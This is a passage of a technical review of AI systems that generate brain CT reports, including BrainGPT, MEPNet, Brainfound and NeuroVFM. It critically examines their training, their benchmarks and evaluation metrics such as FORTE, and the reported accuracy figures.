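The 3D-BrainCT dataset contains 18,885 scans with their reports, from 9,689 patients with Alzheimer's disease scanned at the Taipei hospital between 2010 and 2022. The patients' average age was 82.6. Li and colleagues trained on about 15,200 scans and tested on the other 3,638, with no patient in both groups.

Patients with Alzheimer's disease have strokes and falls like other old people, so the scans include old and fresh lesions as well as normal brains. But most brains of that age have shrunk somewhat and have damaged white matter. A model that mentions shrinkage in every report will usually be right even if it ignores the scan, so the test on the hospital's own patients is easier than it looks.

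The set also has few young people with head injuries and few brain tumours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BrainGPT fails to describe malignant tumours and acute injuries on scans from elsewhere. The results therefore apply to very old patients at one hospital and are weak evidence of how BrainGPT would perform in an emergency department, where patients of any age arrive with a suspected bleed.

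### How the slices reach the language model

BrainGPT starts from Otter, an open multimodal model. LLaVA-Rad, the chest X-ray model from the first section, puts its visual tokens into the same sequence as the words. Otter keeps them apart:

1. An image encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14 turns each slice into visual tokens, one slice at a time. It learned from pictures and captions on the web. Li and colleagues froze it, so it learned nothing from the CT scans.
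2. A small trainable network, the perceiver resampler, condenses these tokens into a fixed number of vectors. This is the connector.
3. Extra layers inside the language model, LLaMA-7B, mix the vectors into the representation of each word.

The extra layers use cross-attention. If $h_t$ is the language model's vector at word position $t$ and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the condensed visual vectors, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

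$$h_t' = h_t + \tanh(g) \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{tj}\, V v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{(Q h_t) \cdot (K v_j)}}{\sum_{k} e^{(Q h_t) \cdot (K v_k)}}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are trainable matrices, and $g$ is a trainable number that controls how strongly the image influences the text. When the model writes about the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), the weights $a_{tj}$ can be larger for the vectors that describe them. Only these layers, the resampler and the word embeddings are trained, so training took only 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors.

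Otter needs the same number of slices from every scan, and Li and colleagues chose 24. The average scan in the dataset has 39, so about 15 slices are dropped from a scan of that size. If they dropped slices evenly, a small bleed that shows on only one of the 39 slices would have nearly a 40% chance of being left out.

### Four instructions

Li and colleagues trained four versions of BrainGPT that differ only in the instruction given with the slices. All four instructions state that the model is a radiology assistant and will receive 24 slices from one study.

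| Version | What the instruction adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing more than a request | "Please generate medical descriptions based on the images" |
| Example | Three sample reports | A report that concludes "several old lacunar infarcts; mild white matter change" |
| Template | A list of questions to answer in order | "is there a change in ventricular and sulci system?" |
| Keyword | Four kinds of detail to include | "Degree: Indicate the intensity or state (e.g., normal, mild, chronic, old, etc)" |

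A lacunar infarct is a small stroke deep in the brain, and the sulci are the grooves on the brain's surface. Li and colleagues call training with the template or the keywords "clinical visual instruction tuning" because those instructions contain medical knowledge about what a report should cover.

The instruction is the same for every patient, so it carries no information about the scan and can only steer the model towards certain topics and a certain style. This can encourage errors. One of the three sample reports describes a midline shift "slightly in regression as compared with previous study", although BrainGPT never receives a previous study. On outside scans the plain version, which had no sample reports, also described a haemorrhage as "mildly in regression", so the model had already learned the phrase from the training reports. The template asks about a "subdural hepatoma" (a liver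 tumour) where it should say haematoma (a collection of blood). This mistake seems to have done no harm, which suggests that the exact wording matters little.

### FORTE step by step

FORTE stands for Feature-Oriented Radiology Task Evaluation. It compares the medical keywords in a generated report with those in the reference report, in four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Some of its keywords |
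|---|---|---|
| Degree | Size, intensity, state | tiny, moderate, chronic, normal, no |
| Landmark | Place in the brain | frontal, subdural, thalamus, midline |
| Feature | What is visible | hemorrhage, infarct, atrophy, shift |
| Impression | Diagnosis or conclusion | subdural hematoma, hydrocephalus, aging change |

Scoring a report takes these steps:

1. Split both reports into sentences and pair each sentence with the one closest in meaning, using vectors from a language model. Brain CT reports are lists, so two good reports can give the same findings in a different order.
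2. Remove the sentences that deny a finding, such as "No midline shift".
3. Collect the keywords in each category and replace synonyms with one representative, so that "tiny", "minimal" and "thin" count as the same word.
4. Compute F1 in each category from the shared, extra and missing keywords, then average the four values.

Li and colleagues give FORTE scores both with and without step 2.

Take an invented reference sentence, "Thin left frontal subdural hematoma with midline shift." It describes blood between the brain and the skull that has pushed the middle of the brain to one side. The draft reads "Minimal right frontal subdural hematoma." If each word counts in every category where the list has it, the scores are:

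- Degree: "thin" and "minimal" are synonyms, so F1 is 1.
- Landmark: the reference has "frontal", "subdural" and "midline", and the draft has the first two. F1 is (2 × 2)/(2 × 2 + 0 + 1) = 0.8.
- Feature: the reference has "hematoma" and "shift", and the draft has only "hematoma". F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67.
- Impression: both have "subdural hematoma", so F1 is 1.

The average is 0.87 for a draft that puts the blood on the wrong side and leaves out the sign that the patient may need surgery. The keyword list, as Li and colleagues printed it, has no entry for "left" or "right". Three other drafts of the same sentence show how the score behaves:

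| Draft | Degree | Landmark | Feature | Impression | FORTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thin right frontal subdural hematoma with midline shift." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Thin left frontal subdural hematoma. No midline shift." (all sentences) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| The same draft, negated sentence removed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.87 |

A draft that puts a finding on the wrong side gets a perfect score. A false "No midline shift" lowers the score by 0.08 if the sentence is scored, because "midline" and "shift" match and only the extra "no" counts against it. If the sentence is removed before scoring, the false denial lowers the score by 0.13, the same as not mentioning the shift. Clinically the two mistakes differ, because a surgeon may check the midline if the report omits it but probably won't if the report calls it normal. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of what makes a good measure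 of report quality, treats false negation as an error that can lead to serious misdiagnosis.

FORTE also doesn't record which keywords belong together. "Chronic frontal infarct and tiny occipital hematoma" has the same keywords as "Chronic occipital infarct and tiny frontal hematoma", so both get the same score. FORTE gives credit for a few routine phrases, such as "recommend" and "aging change", which count as impressions. For patients in their eighties, a model can often match "aging change" without using the scan.

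FORTE accepts synonyms, covers far more than CheXbert's 14 categories, and scores size, location, finding and diagnosis separately. Because it uses a keyword list, a hospital can calculate it with little computing power and trace every lost point to a word. Like FORTE, other measures commonly ignore which side a finding is on. *RadRef* (2026), a new measure for chest X-ray reports, doesn't score laterality or severity. But CT models still make mistakes on these details. In *Adapting 2D Multi-Modal Large Language Model for 3D CT Image Analysis* (2026), the new model correctly names a haematoma and the pressure it puts on the brain, but sometimes gets a lesion's location or severity wrong.

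### Where the 0.71 and the 44.35 come from

The keyword version scored highest on FORTE, with an average F1 of 0.71 (0.661 for degree, 0.706 for landmark, 0.693 for feature and 0.779 for impression). Its BLEU-1, a word-overlap score, was 44.35 out of 100. Both scores depend heavily on how the text is prepared.

| Keyword version | Whole reports | Sentences paired | Negated sentences also removed |
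|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 28.55 | 34.96 | 44.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 29.45 | 37.46 | 47.60 |
| CIDEr-R | 31.26 | 153.30 | 211.77 |
| FORTE | 0.576 | not given separately | 0.710 |

(CIDEr-R, which runs from 0 to 1,000, is another overlap score and gives more weight to rare words.)

The reports are the same in every column. Li and colleagues removed the negated sentences because BrainGPT wrote far too many of them, which they call an "interpretation spree". BrainGPT listed absent findings indiscriminately, whereas radiologists mention them when they matter for the patient. Removing these sentences from the score keeps them from obscuring the positive findings, but it also hides a real fault, because the doctor still has to read them. Some negated sentences are also essential, such as "No intracranial haemorrhage", which may be the most urgent sentence in the report for a patient with a suspected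 stroke.

The preparation also distorts a comparison with other models. Li and colleagues compare BrainGPT's 44.35 with the 32.31 that Med-PaLM M, a Google model 12 times the size of BrainGPT, scored on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, and present the result as state of the art. BrainGPT's score for whole reports is 28.55, lower than Med-PaLM M's. The comparison is doubtful in any case, because brain CT reports from one Taiwanese hospital may be more or less repetitive than chest X-ray reports from Boston.

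The choice of instruction affected FORTE less than removing sentences did. On all sentences, FORTE rose from 0.474 for the plain version to 0.534 with examples, 0.573 with the template and 0.576 with the keywords. After sentences were removed, the scores ranged only from 0.665 to 0.710. The template and keyword versions did not differ significantly before or after the removal. The keyword instruction lists the four categories that FORTE scores, so some of its advantage over the plain version may come from telling the model what is scored.

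All four versions easily beat the untuned Otter, which had a BLEU-1 of 8.73 and had not been trained to write brain CT reports. A more useful baseline would have been a single fixed report for every patient, like the one Corbière and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, but describing brain shrinkage, white matter change and old lacunar infarcts. For patients this old, a fixed report might get a respectable FORTE score, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 0.71 comes from the scans.

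### FORTE and radiologists' judgement

To support FORTE, Li and colleagues showed that it correlates only weakly with the older measures (below 0.5), while those correlate strongly with one another (above 0.7). They conclude that FORTE captures something the others miss. It may, but weak correlation is not enough to show this, because random scores would also correlate weakly with BLEU. The evidence lacks a comparison with radiologists' judgements, like those made for GREEN and RadCliQ.

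The closest tests use reports on other parts of the body. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight measures on chest CT reports, but not FORTE. They had a language model insert errors into correct reports, mostly wrong sides and false negations. When a report had several errors, GREEN fell by 0.61 and RadGraph F1 by 0.40, but BERTScore fell by only 0.02. They then asked clinical experts to rate the 175 reports on which the measures disagreed most. GREEN had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 for the word-overlap scores.

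One measure in that study, CRG, compares lists of findings marked present or absent and ignores wording. Its scores barely changed when the researchers rephrased the reports, but they correlated negatively with the experts' judgments. FORTE also reduces a report to a list, so its tolerance of synonyms does not guarantee that radiologists would agree with its ranking. The CRG result comes from two reviewers and deliberately chosen hard cases, so it is a reason to test FORTE but does not show that FORTE has the same problem.

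In September 2026, Corbière and colleagues released a public dataset for such a test on body CT, but brain CT still needs its own. The dataset contains 300 altered reports on chest and abdominal scans. Board-certified radiologists marked the category and significance of each error, and they disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed.

Other developers have adopted FORTE. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Astra, a report generator, on 90,678 chest and abdominal scans, using a reward modelled on FORTE in reinforcement learning. They wrote new keyword lists and matched keywords only within the same body region, so a "nodule" in the lung no longer matches a "nodule" in the liver. This partly fixes the problem of unlinked words. Astra's FORTE scores were 24% to 66% higher than the second-best model's on four public datasets. As with UniRG-CXR and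 RadCliQ, a high score on the measure on which the reward was based is weak evidence. Astra's lead on a disease-level measure from a separate labelling program is more convincing.

### Midline shift on the CQ500 scans

The 0.91 figure comes from CQ500, a public set of head CT scans from New Delhi. Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings*, assembled its 491 scans in two batches. They included every eligible scan from a 30-day period in the smaller batch and searched for scans with bleeds and skull fractures for the larger one. Three radiologists with 8 to 20 years of experience read each scan without the patient's history, and the majority vote decided the findings. A midline shift counted only if it was more than 5 mm.

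Li and colleagues used 133 of these scans, all without contrast dye and with 23 to 40 slices, like their own. They searched BrainGPT's reports for three findings and compared the results with the radiologists' labels. The next table gives ranges across the four versions. Its last column is the accuracy you would get by answering "no" for every scan in the full CQ500 set.

| Finding | All sentences | Negated sentences removed | Always "no" |
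|---|---|---|---|
| Midline shift | 35% to 38% | 86% to 91% | 87% |
| Haemorrhage | 43% to 50% | 59% to 61% | 58% |
| Mass effect (pressure on the brain) | 71% to 75% | not given | 74% |

The rise in accuracy for midline shift from 38% to 91% almost certainly comes from a correction to the scoring. A keyword search counts a report that says "No midline shift" as positive because it contains "midline shift". Once negated statements are removed, only reports that claim a shift count as positive, so accuracy rises even though the model's reports are unchanged.

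The last column shows a more serious problem. In the full set, 65 of 491 scans show a midline shift, so a program that never reports one is right 87% of the time. If the 133 scans have a similar mix, BrainGPT did about as well as a program that never reports the finding on mass effect, and at best slightly better on haemorrhage and midline shift. With 133 scans, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 91% runs from about 85% to 95%, which includes 87%.

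Accuracy also doesn't show how many midline shifts BrainGPT missed, which is what matters to a patient. At the same mix, about 18 of the 133 patients would have a midline shift, and an accuracy of 91% means 12 wrong answers. BrainGPT would have found only 6 of the 18 shifts if all 12 errors were missed shifts, and all 18 if they were all false alarms. The paper doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, which would show how the errors were split.

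Midline shift is also one of the easier signs on a brain scan, since a displacement of more than 5 mm makes the whole image asymmetric. Haemorrhage is more urgent to detect in a suspected stroke, and 61% is a poor result for it. The scans contain enough information for better detection. In 2018, Chilamkurthy and colleagues' own classifiers, trained on hand-labelled slices, reached an area under the curve of 0.94 for haemorrhage and 0.97 for midline shift on CQ500. The area under the curve is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen scan with the finding higher than a randomly chosen scan without it.

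BrainGPT mentioned findings such as atrophy, infarcts and enlarged ventricles about as often on CQ500 as in its training data. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned the language of brain CT reports, but it was probably repeating what its training patients had. The average ages in the two CQ500 batches were 43 and 52, so atrophy should be much rarer there than in the training data from Taipei.

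### Eleven physicians and six pairs of reports

Li and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They showed 2 radiologists, 2 neurologists and 7 other doctors six pairs of reports, each with one by BrainGPT and one by a radiologist. The doctors had to decide which report was BrainGPT's, first from the text alone and then with the CT images.

| | Text only | With the images |
|---|---|---|
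| BrainGPT's reports judged human | 49 of 66 (74%) | 37 of 66 (56%) |
| Radiologists' reports judged human | 31 of 66 (47%) | 33 of 66 (50%) |

The 74% is a share of the doctors' judgements about only six generated reports. Li and colleagues describe the examples they print from the test as high-quality, so they probably didn't pick the six at random. The doctors judged real reports to be human-written about half the time, and generated ones considerably more often. A plausible reason is that BrainGPT's reports resemble the typical report more closely than any single radiologist's do. Many of the doctors' reasons were about style, such as how familiar the voice was or how vague the details were. They became more suspicious of the generated reports once they had the images.

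Nobody asked the doctors whether the reports were correct, and several were wrong. In one pair, the radiologist suspected a lacunar infarct "at the left anterior basal ganglia". BrainGPT reported "Several lacunar infarcts in the right lentiform nucleus", which is in the basal ganglia on the opposite side, and added an old stroke in the cerebellum that the radiologist hadn't mentioned. Only 2 of the 11 doctors answered correctly about this pair from the text, and 3 when they could see the images.

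In another pair, BrainGPT found the main problem, a large haematoma on the left with the midline pushed to the right. It also described a surgical "bone defect", although the radiologist had written that the skull was intact. This report had a BLEU-1 of 14, while a different report that left out two old strokes but otherwise repeated the radiologist's standard sentences had a BLEU-1 of 78. So word overlap ranked the two badly, and the doctors' judgements could not have corrected the ranking.

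Li and colleagues mention that human evaluators considered only 53% of the reports from Google's Med-Gemini-3D clinically valid. This is lower than BrainGPT's 74%, but clinical validity is a more useful measure.

### Design choices for CT input

*Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (Baharoon, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares different encoders and language models for chest, abdominal and pelvic CT, which Li and colleagues did not do in their study. Baharoon, Ma and colleagues trained on 1,287 cases from two hospitals in Shenzhen and tested on 400. Their baseline system encodes whole volumes of 32 slices, each 256 × 256 pixels, in blocks of 4 × 16 × 16, which gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 visual tokens. They changed one part of this system at a time and measured the average GREEN score.

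| Part changed | Choices and GREEN scores |
|---|---|
| Connector | Pooling that keeps the 3D layout 0.366; simple network 0.346; TokenPacker, which interpolates to a coarser grid 0.343 |
| Language model | 2 billion parameters 0.359; 4 billion 0.366; 8 billion 0.359; 14 billion 0.370 |
| Training of the language model | Frozen 0.366; small added weights (LoRA) 0.336; all weights 0.271 |
| Input size | 32 slices at 256 × 256 0.366; 32 slices at 512 × 512 0.328; 64 slices at 512 × 512, in crops 0.344 |
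| Organ outlines from a separate program | Without 0.366; with 0.372 |

The size of the language model hardly mattered, which supports BrainGPT's use of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, at least when there are few reports to learn from. Training more of the language model probably hurt performance because 1,287 cases are so few that the model memorises them. The opposite could well be true with hundreds of thousands of reports.

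The result for input size is less intuitive because a sharper picture contains more information, but the encoder had learned from volumes of the smaller size, and the sharper input has four times as many tokens. A brain model with a new encoder might still benefit from thin slices and full resolution, because a thin bleed can cover very few points. Baharoon and colleagues did not test brain scans, and differences of 0.004 or less are probably noise with 400 cases.

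Their last experiment is a good argument for FORTE's removal of negated sentences. Without using the scan, a program searched each finished report for organs it didn't mention and added a stock sentence declaring them normal. This raised the average GREEN score from 0.392 to 0.470, more than any of the changes to the model did, and the pelvis score from 0.526 to 0.708. BLEU fell, and RaTEScore, which weights diagnostically important terms, stayed almost the same. A measure that ignores denials would give the added sentences no credit, while one that counts them needs some way to tell whether a denial is based on the image.

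### MEPNet and uneven learning

BrainGPT uses the same four instructions for every scan. MEPNet, presented by Zhang, Shi and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2025, instead gives the language model separate information about each brain region and each type of lesion. The researchers argue that models learn these unevenly. In their example, a classifier's training loss was 0.25 for "high density", the bright look of fresh blood, but 3.87 for "low density", the darker look of swelling or an old stroke. A language model trained on such signals will tend to repeat what it has learned well and neglect the rest.

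MEPNet converts each loss $\ell$ into a score between 0 and 1 and then into a word:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\ell}$$

| Region or lesion | Loss | Score | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High density | 0.25 | 0.22 | proficient |
| Thalamus | 0.79 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Basal ganglia | 1.54 | 0.79 | limited |
| Low density | 3.87 | 0.98 | inadequate |

For each item, the prompt contains its name, a vector that summarises how it looks in this scan, and the word. The vector comes from attention layers that also use a graph of which lesions tend to occur in which regions. The language model, LLaMA3-8B, can so learn to rely less on the vectors marked "inadequate" and attend more to the parts it has neglected.

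Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained and tested on two Chinese sets, one with 2,048 reports and one with 6,007. On the smaller set they checked 24 keywords. Without the additions, the system had an F1 of 33.7. The vectors raised it to 44.0 and the words then raised it to 51.4, so both seem to help. The advantage over earlier models is much less certain. In the main comparison, MEPNet has an F1 of 52.0 against 51.4 for the best earlier model, WGAM-HI, but in the experiments on its parts the full MEPNet also has 51.4. With about 400 test scans, a gap of 0.6 would mean little in any case. MEPNet's reports include more of the right keywords (a recall of 68.9 against 66.8), but its precision is slightly lower, and roughly half of the keywords it writes are not in the radiologist's report.

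When Zhang, Shi and colleagues added their classifier's decisions to the prompt, F1 fell from 51.4 to 46.6. They suspect that the language model copied the labels instead of using the visual vectors, and so repeated the classifier's mistakes in the reports. This conflicts with the chest CT work by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, who got more findings into the reports by using a classifier to decide what was present. Their classifier gave extra weight to rare findings, which may be why using its decisions helped.

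MEPNet's keywords share FORTE's weakness, because "basal ganglia region" matches on either side. For one patient with a bleed on the left, the system without MEPNet's additions placed the bleed in the right basal ganglia and described it pressing on the right ventricle, but reported that the midline had shifted to the right. A bleed normally pushes the midline away from itself, so a radiologist could spot the contradiction from the report alone. The full MEPNet placed the bleed on the correct side.

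## Brainfound and NeuroVFM: brain scan models trained on hospital archives

Developers of brain scan models such as BrainGPT and MEPNet have far less public data to learn from than developers of chest X-ray models do, partly because a head scan includes the patient's face. Software can reconstruct the face from the scan, and a face recognition program may then match it to a photograph, so deleting the patient's name does not make the scan anonymous. Few public head scans come with reports. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, tested their model, Neuro-VL, on 24 public datasets, only two of which included radiologists' reports.

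Large hospitals have hundreds of thousands of head scans with reports, and their own researchers can train models on them without publishing the scans, which can reveal patients' faces. Brainfound was trained on the archive of a Beijing hospital and NeuroVFM on that of the University of Michigan's health system.

### What removing the face does to a report generator

The alternative is to remove the face from a scan before sharing it. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public American collection, now does this for some head datasets and restricts access to others. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, tested how much removing faces harms report generation. They trained a model on 33,128 emergency head CT scans from two Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore. The model's design is close to BrainGPT's, with a frozen image encoder, the Otter framework and 30 slices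 per scan.

They then ran 200 of the scans through three programs that hide the face. QuickShear deletes everything in front of a plane between the face and the brain. PyDeface aligns a standard mask with the head and deletes what the mask covers. The third, mri_reface, replaces the patient's face with an average one. Three physicians compared each generated report with the radiologist's and scored it from 1 (unacceptable) to 6 (clinically equivalent), without knowing which version of the scan the generated report came from.

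| Version of the scan | Face still recognisable | Other anatomy damaged | BLEU-1 | Physicians' average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.33 | 4.75 |
| mri_reface | 0% | 0% | 0.31 | 2.35 |
| PyDeface | 5% to 10% | 3% to 4% | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| QuickShear | 14% to 19% | 5% to 8% | 0.29 | 2.16 |

(The two failure columns give ranges over this set and two sets of MRI scans.)

The marks fell by half although the programs mostly changed tissue outside the brain. BLEU-1 fell by 0.04 at most, so a developer relying on it would hardly have noticed the decline. Wang and colleagues recommend mri_reface, which makes sense for measuring the brain's ventricles because its errors there were small. For report generation, it was only slightly better than deleting the face.

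The true loss may be smaller than the measured one. Wang and colleagues count all 33,128 scans as training data and drew the 200 test scans from the same collection. If the model trained on the test scans, it may have partly memorised their reports, and changing the images would then have lowered its marks more than it would for new patients. One physician also gave every report on an original scan a 5, which suggests that they used the scale rather coarsely.

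Even a smaller loss would matter, because a model trained on intact scans could do badly on a public test set with faces removed, and one trained on public scans with faces removed could do badly on real patients.

### Brainfound's three training stages

Zhang, Gao and colleagues presented Brainfound in *A multi-modal foundation model for brain disease diagnosis and medical imaging* (*Patterns*, April 2026). They began with 630,992 brain CT scans from the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing and kept 105,184, about one in six, that had clear images and informative reports. This selection gives the model better examples but leaves out many of the blurred scans and terse reports found in routine practice. They also added 68,653 MRI scans.

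Training starts with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The team adds random noise to a slice and trains the network to work out what the noise was. In the standard form, which they follow,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean slice, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps, so the last $x_t$ is almost pure noise. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ also receives the step number $t$ and a description $c$ of the scan type and display window. To separate noise from anatomy, it has to learn what a brain slice normally looks like, which it can do without reports or labels. The pretrained network seems useful when labels are scarce. With an eighth of a 220-scan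 training set in which doctors had outlined the bleeding, Brainfound outlined bleeds better than three other models.

The next stage trains Brainfound to match scans with reports, much as LLaVA-Rad's encoder learned to do with chest X-rays. A small network first combines the vectors of all the slices into one vector for the scan. ChineseBERT, a language model for Chinese, encodes the reports. Brainfound can then classify a scan by comparing its vector with those of several short phrases, such as the Chinese for "cerebral haemorrhage", and choosing the closest.

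Zhang and colleagues call this "zero-shot" classification, which normally means that the model had no training for the task. But a program had extracted the test's five categories (normal, haemorrhage, ischaemia, fracture and tumour) from the CT reports and added them to the training texts, so the model had in effect been trained for the task. On 588 scans from the same hospital, it reached an area under the curve of 0.96 for both haemorrhage and tumours.

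In the last stage, the team connects the image encoder to InternLM, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and trains both on questions and conversations that GPT models wrote from the hospital's reports. This version answers doctors' questions about a scan.

Brainfound generates its reports with a much smaller text decoder instead of InternLM. The decoder is a six-layer network based on Chinese BERT that the team trained during the matching stage. The report results therefore show what a good encoder can do with a modest text generator, and provide little evidence about InternLM.

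### 990 scans and 33 ratings

Brainfound wrote reports on 990 CT scans from the PLA General Hospital that were not in its training data. It scored 0.53 on BLEU-1 and 0.32 on METEOR, compared with 0.25 and 0.16 for GPT-4V. Much of this lead may come from familiarity with the hospital's phrasing, since Brainfound had trained on more than 100,000 of its reports and GPT-4V had only a prompt.

The team therefore asked five radiologists from three hospitals to judge the reports for 33 randomly chosen scans. For overall impression, Brainfound averaged 3.95, against 2.60 for GPT-4V. For the number of lesions, the scores were 3.48 for Brainfound and 1.54 for GPT-4V.

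The 3.95 out of 4 is mostly a relative score. According to the methods section, the radiologists ranked the reports from the four systems, giving 4 points to the best and 1 to the worst, with 0 for an unacceptable report. A system that came first in 95% of the rankings and second in the rest would average 3.95. A report with a significant omission can still rank first if the other three are worse. Zhang and colleagues claim a gain of "nearly 50%" over the leading baseline, but this compares ranking points, so it doesn't mean half as many errors.

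The other three systems were weak baselines. GPT-4V dates from 2023 and had already done badly on chest X-rays, and by April 2026 GPT-5 had been available for eight months. RadFM and MiniGPT-Med are general medical models that had not been trained on this hospital's reports.

The raters were co-authors of the paper. They weren't told the source of each report, but a radiologist could probably tell a Beijing hospital's reporting style from GPT-4V's. The sample of 33 cases is also very small for judging safety. Even if none of the 33 reports had contained a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/33, or 9%.

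In a separate test, the question-answering version of Brainfound correctly answered 78.5% of 229 multiple-choice questions about 70 scans. The best score among radiologists with two to five years of experience was 73.9%, and GPT-4V scored 53.1%. Brainfound's lead over the best radiologist was about 11 questions, which could easily be chance, since there were three or four questions per scan and answers about the same scan aren't independent.

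### How NeuroVFM learns from scans without reports

NeuroVFM is an image encoder that Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues trained on the archive of Michigan Medicine and described in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (*Nature Medicine*, July 2026). The archive yielded 566,915 head and neck studies containing 5.24 million volumes, 1.59 million of them CT and the rest MRI. (One study usually includes several volumes, such as different MRI sequences.) NeuroVFM could also learn from the about 123,000 studies that had no matching report.

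The training method cuts each volume into blocks of 4 × 16 × 16 points, which at the chosen resolution are cubes 16 mm on a side. It hides most of the blocks inside the head and trains the network to predict them from the rest. An earlier version of the paper, *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* by Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025), reports that about 85% are hidden. In half of the training examples, the outer parts of the head are visible and the network predicts deep structures such as the brainstem. In the other half it does the reverse.

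The network predicts vectors and not the densities themselves:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\Delta_y} \left\lVert P_\phi\big(\Delta_y,\, E_\theta(x)\big) - \text{sg}\big(E_{\bar{\theta}}(y)\big) \right\rVert_{\text{smooth L1}}$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the volume and $y$ is the hidden part. The encoder $E_\theta$ turns the visible blocks into vectors. The predictor $P_\phi$ estimates the hidden blocks' vectors from these vectors and from markers $\Delta_y$ for the hidden blocks' positions. The target comes from a second encoder, $E_{\bar{\theta}}$, which processes the whole volume. The loss is the "smooth L1" distance between estimate and target, which grows with the square of small differences and in proportion to large ones.

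Without a safeguard, the encoder could reach a loss of zero by giving every block the same vector. The "sg" (stop-gradient) prevents training from adjusting the second encoder directly. Its weights instead follow the first encoder's slowly:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow m\,\bar{\theta} + (1 - m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ just below 1. In practice, this usually keeps the vectors from collapsing into one.

If the visible blocks show that the midline has moved to the left, a large bleed or tumour on the right is more likely, and a predictor that has learned this connection gets a lower loss. The predictor never has to guess the random speckle in a CT image, which seems to help. The team trained a second network, NeuroMAE, on the same scans to fill in the missing densities themselves, and it did worse at diagnosis.

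To measure diagnosis, the team froze each encoder and trained small classifiers on its vectors, using labels that GPT-4.1-mini had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The test covered about 50,000 studies from the year after the training period. Over 82 CT diagnoses, NeuroVFM's average area under the curve was 92.7 out of 100, and over 74 MRI diagnoses it was 92.5. Its lead over the other encoders, averaged over both types of scan, was small:

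| Encoder | Training data | NeuroVFM's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| HLIP | Michigan scans with their reports | 0.98 |
| NeuroMAE | Michigan scans, predicting densities | 1.55 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion photographs from the web | 2.24 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million pictures and captions from medical papers | 2.88 |

Kondepudi and colleagues present the results as evidence for "health system learning", their name for training on a hospital's uncurated records. The comparison supports a more modest claim, because an encoder trained on web photographs came within 2.24 points of NeuroVFM once its classifiers were trained on Michigan's labels. Those labels also came from the archive, so the reports may be at least as useful as the scans.

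About a third of the patients in the test year also had scans in the training data, but removing them hardly changed the results. NeuroVFM's performance at other hospitals is less certain. It was clearly better than HLIP at recognising Alzheimer's disease on outside MRI scans, but HLIP did better on most findings in CQ500, the Indian head CT set on which Li and colleagues tested BrainGPT.

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) presents a similar encoder, Neuro-JEPA, from New York University (NYU). It beat NeuroVFM on patients from both NYU and Massachusetts General Hospital, but by a much larger margin at NYU. Some of each model's advantage evidently comes from testing it on patients from the institution that developed it.

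### Adding a language model

To generate text from the encoder's output, Kondepudi and colleagues connected the encoder to Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. A single study can produce more than 20,000 visual tokens. The connector condenses each volume to 64 vectors. An MRI study with 12 volumes, the most common number at Michigan, therefore reaches the language model as 768 vectors.

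GPT-4.1-mini reduced the radiologists' reports to lists of key findings, which served as the training targets. The team also sampled studies with rare diagnoses more often during training, which should make the model less likely to write a stock sentence. They trained the connector first, with everything else frozen, and then the connector and language model together. The instruction was always to list the positive findings.

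The output is therefore shorter than a radiology report. It leaves out stock negative statements such as "no haemorrhage" and "no fracture", which BrainGPT wrote often. But when the output doesn't mention a finding, a doctor can't tell whether it is absent from the scan or the model missed it.

### The test against GPT-5 and Claude

The team compared this system with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 studies. Experts chose the studies to include equal numbers of CT and MRI scans, and equal numbers of urgent, routine and normal cases. Each model listed its findings, and a language model then sorted the study into one of the three urgency groups from the list alone. When given the radiologists' findings instead, the language model sorted more than 96% of studies correctly, so most wrong answers came from errors in the lists.

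NeuroVFM's lists led to the right group 11.0 percentage points more often than GPT-5's and 20.3 points more often than Claude's. One expert checked the lists from NeuroVFM and GPT-5 for key findings. About 10% of NeuroVFM's were wrong, compared with 20% of GPT-5's, and NeuroVFM also invented fewer findings and confused left and right less often. Three experts preferred NeuroVFM's list more than twice as often as GPT-5's, and they agreed well (Fleiss' kappa = 0.718).

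All three experts co-wrote the paper, and the neurosurgeon Todd Hollon, who counted the errors, leads the laboratory that built the model. The team put both models' findings into the same format and hid their source. This should have removed the most obvious clues, though perhaps not differences in how Michigan and GPT-5 describe scans. The experts in the preference test compared the lists with the radiologist's report, which may be incomplete.

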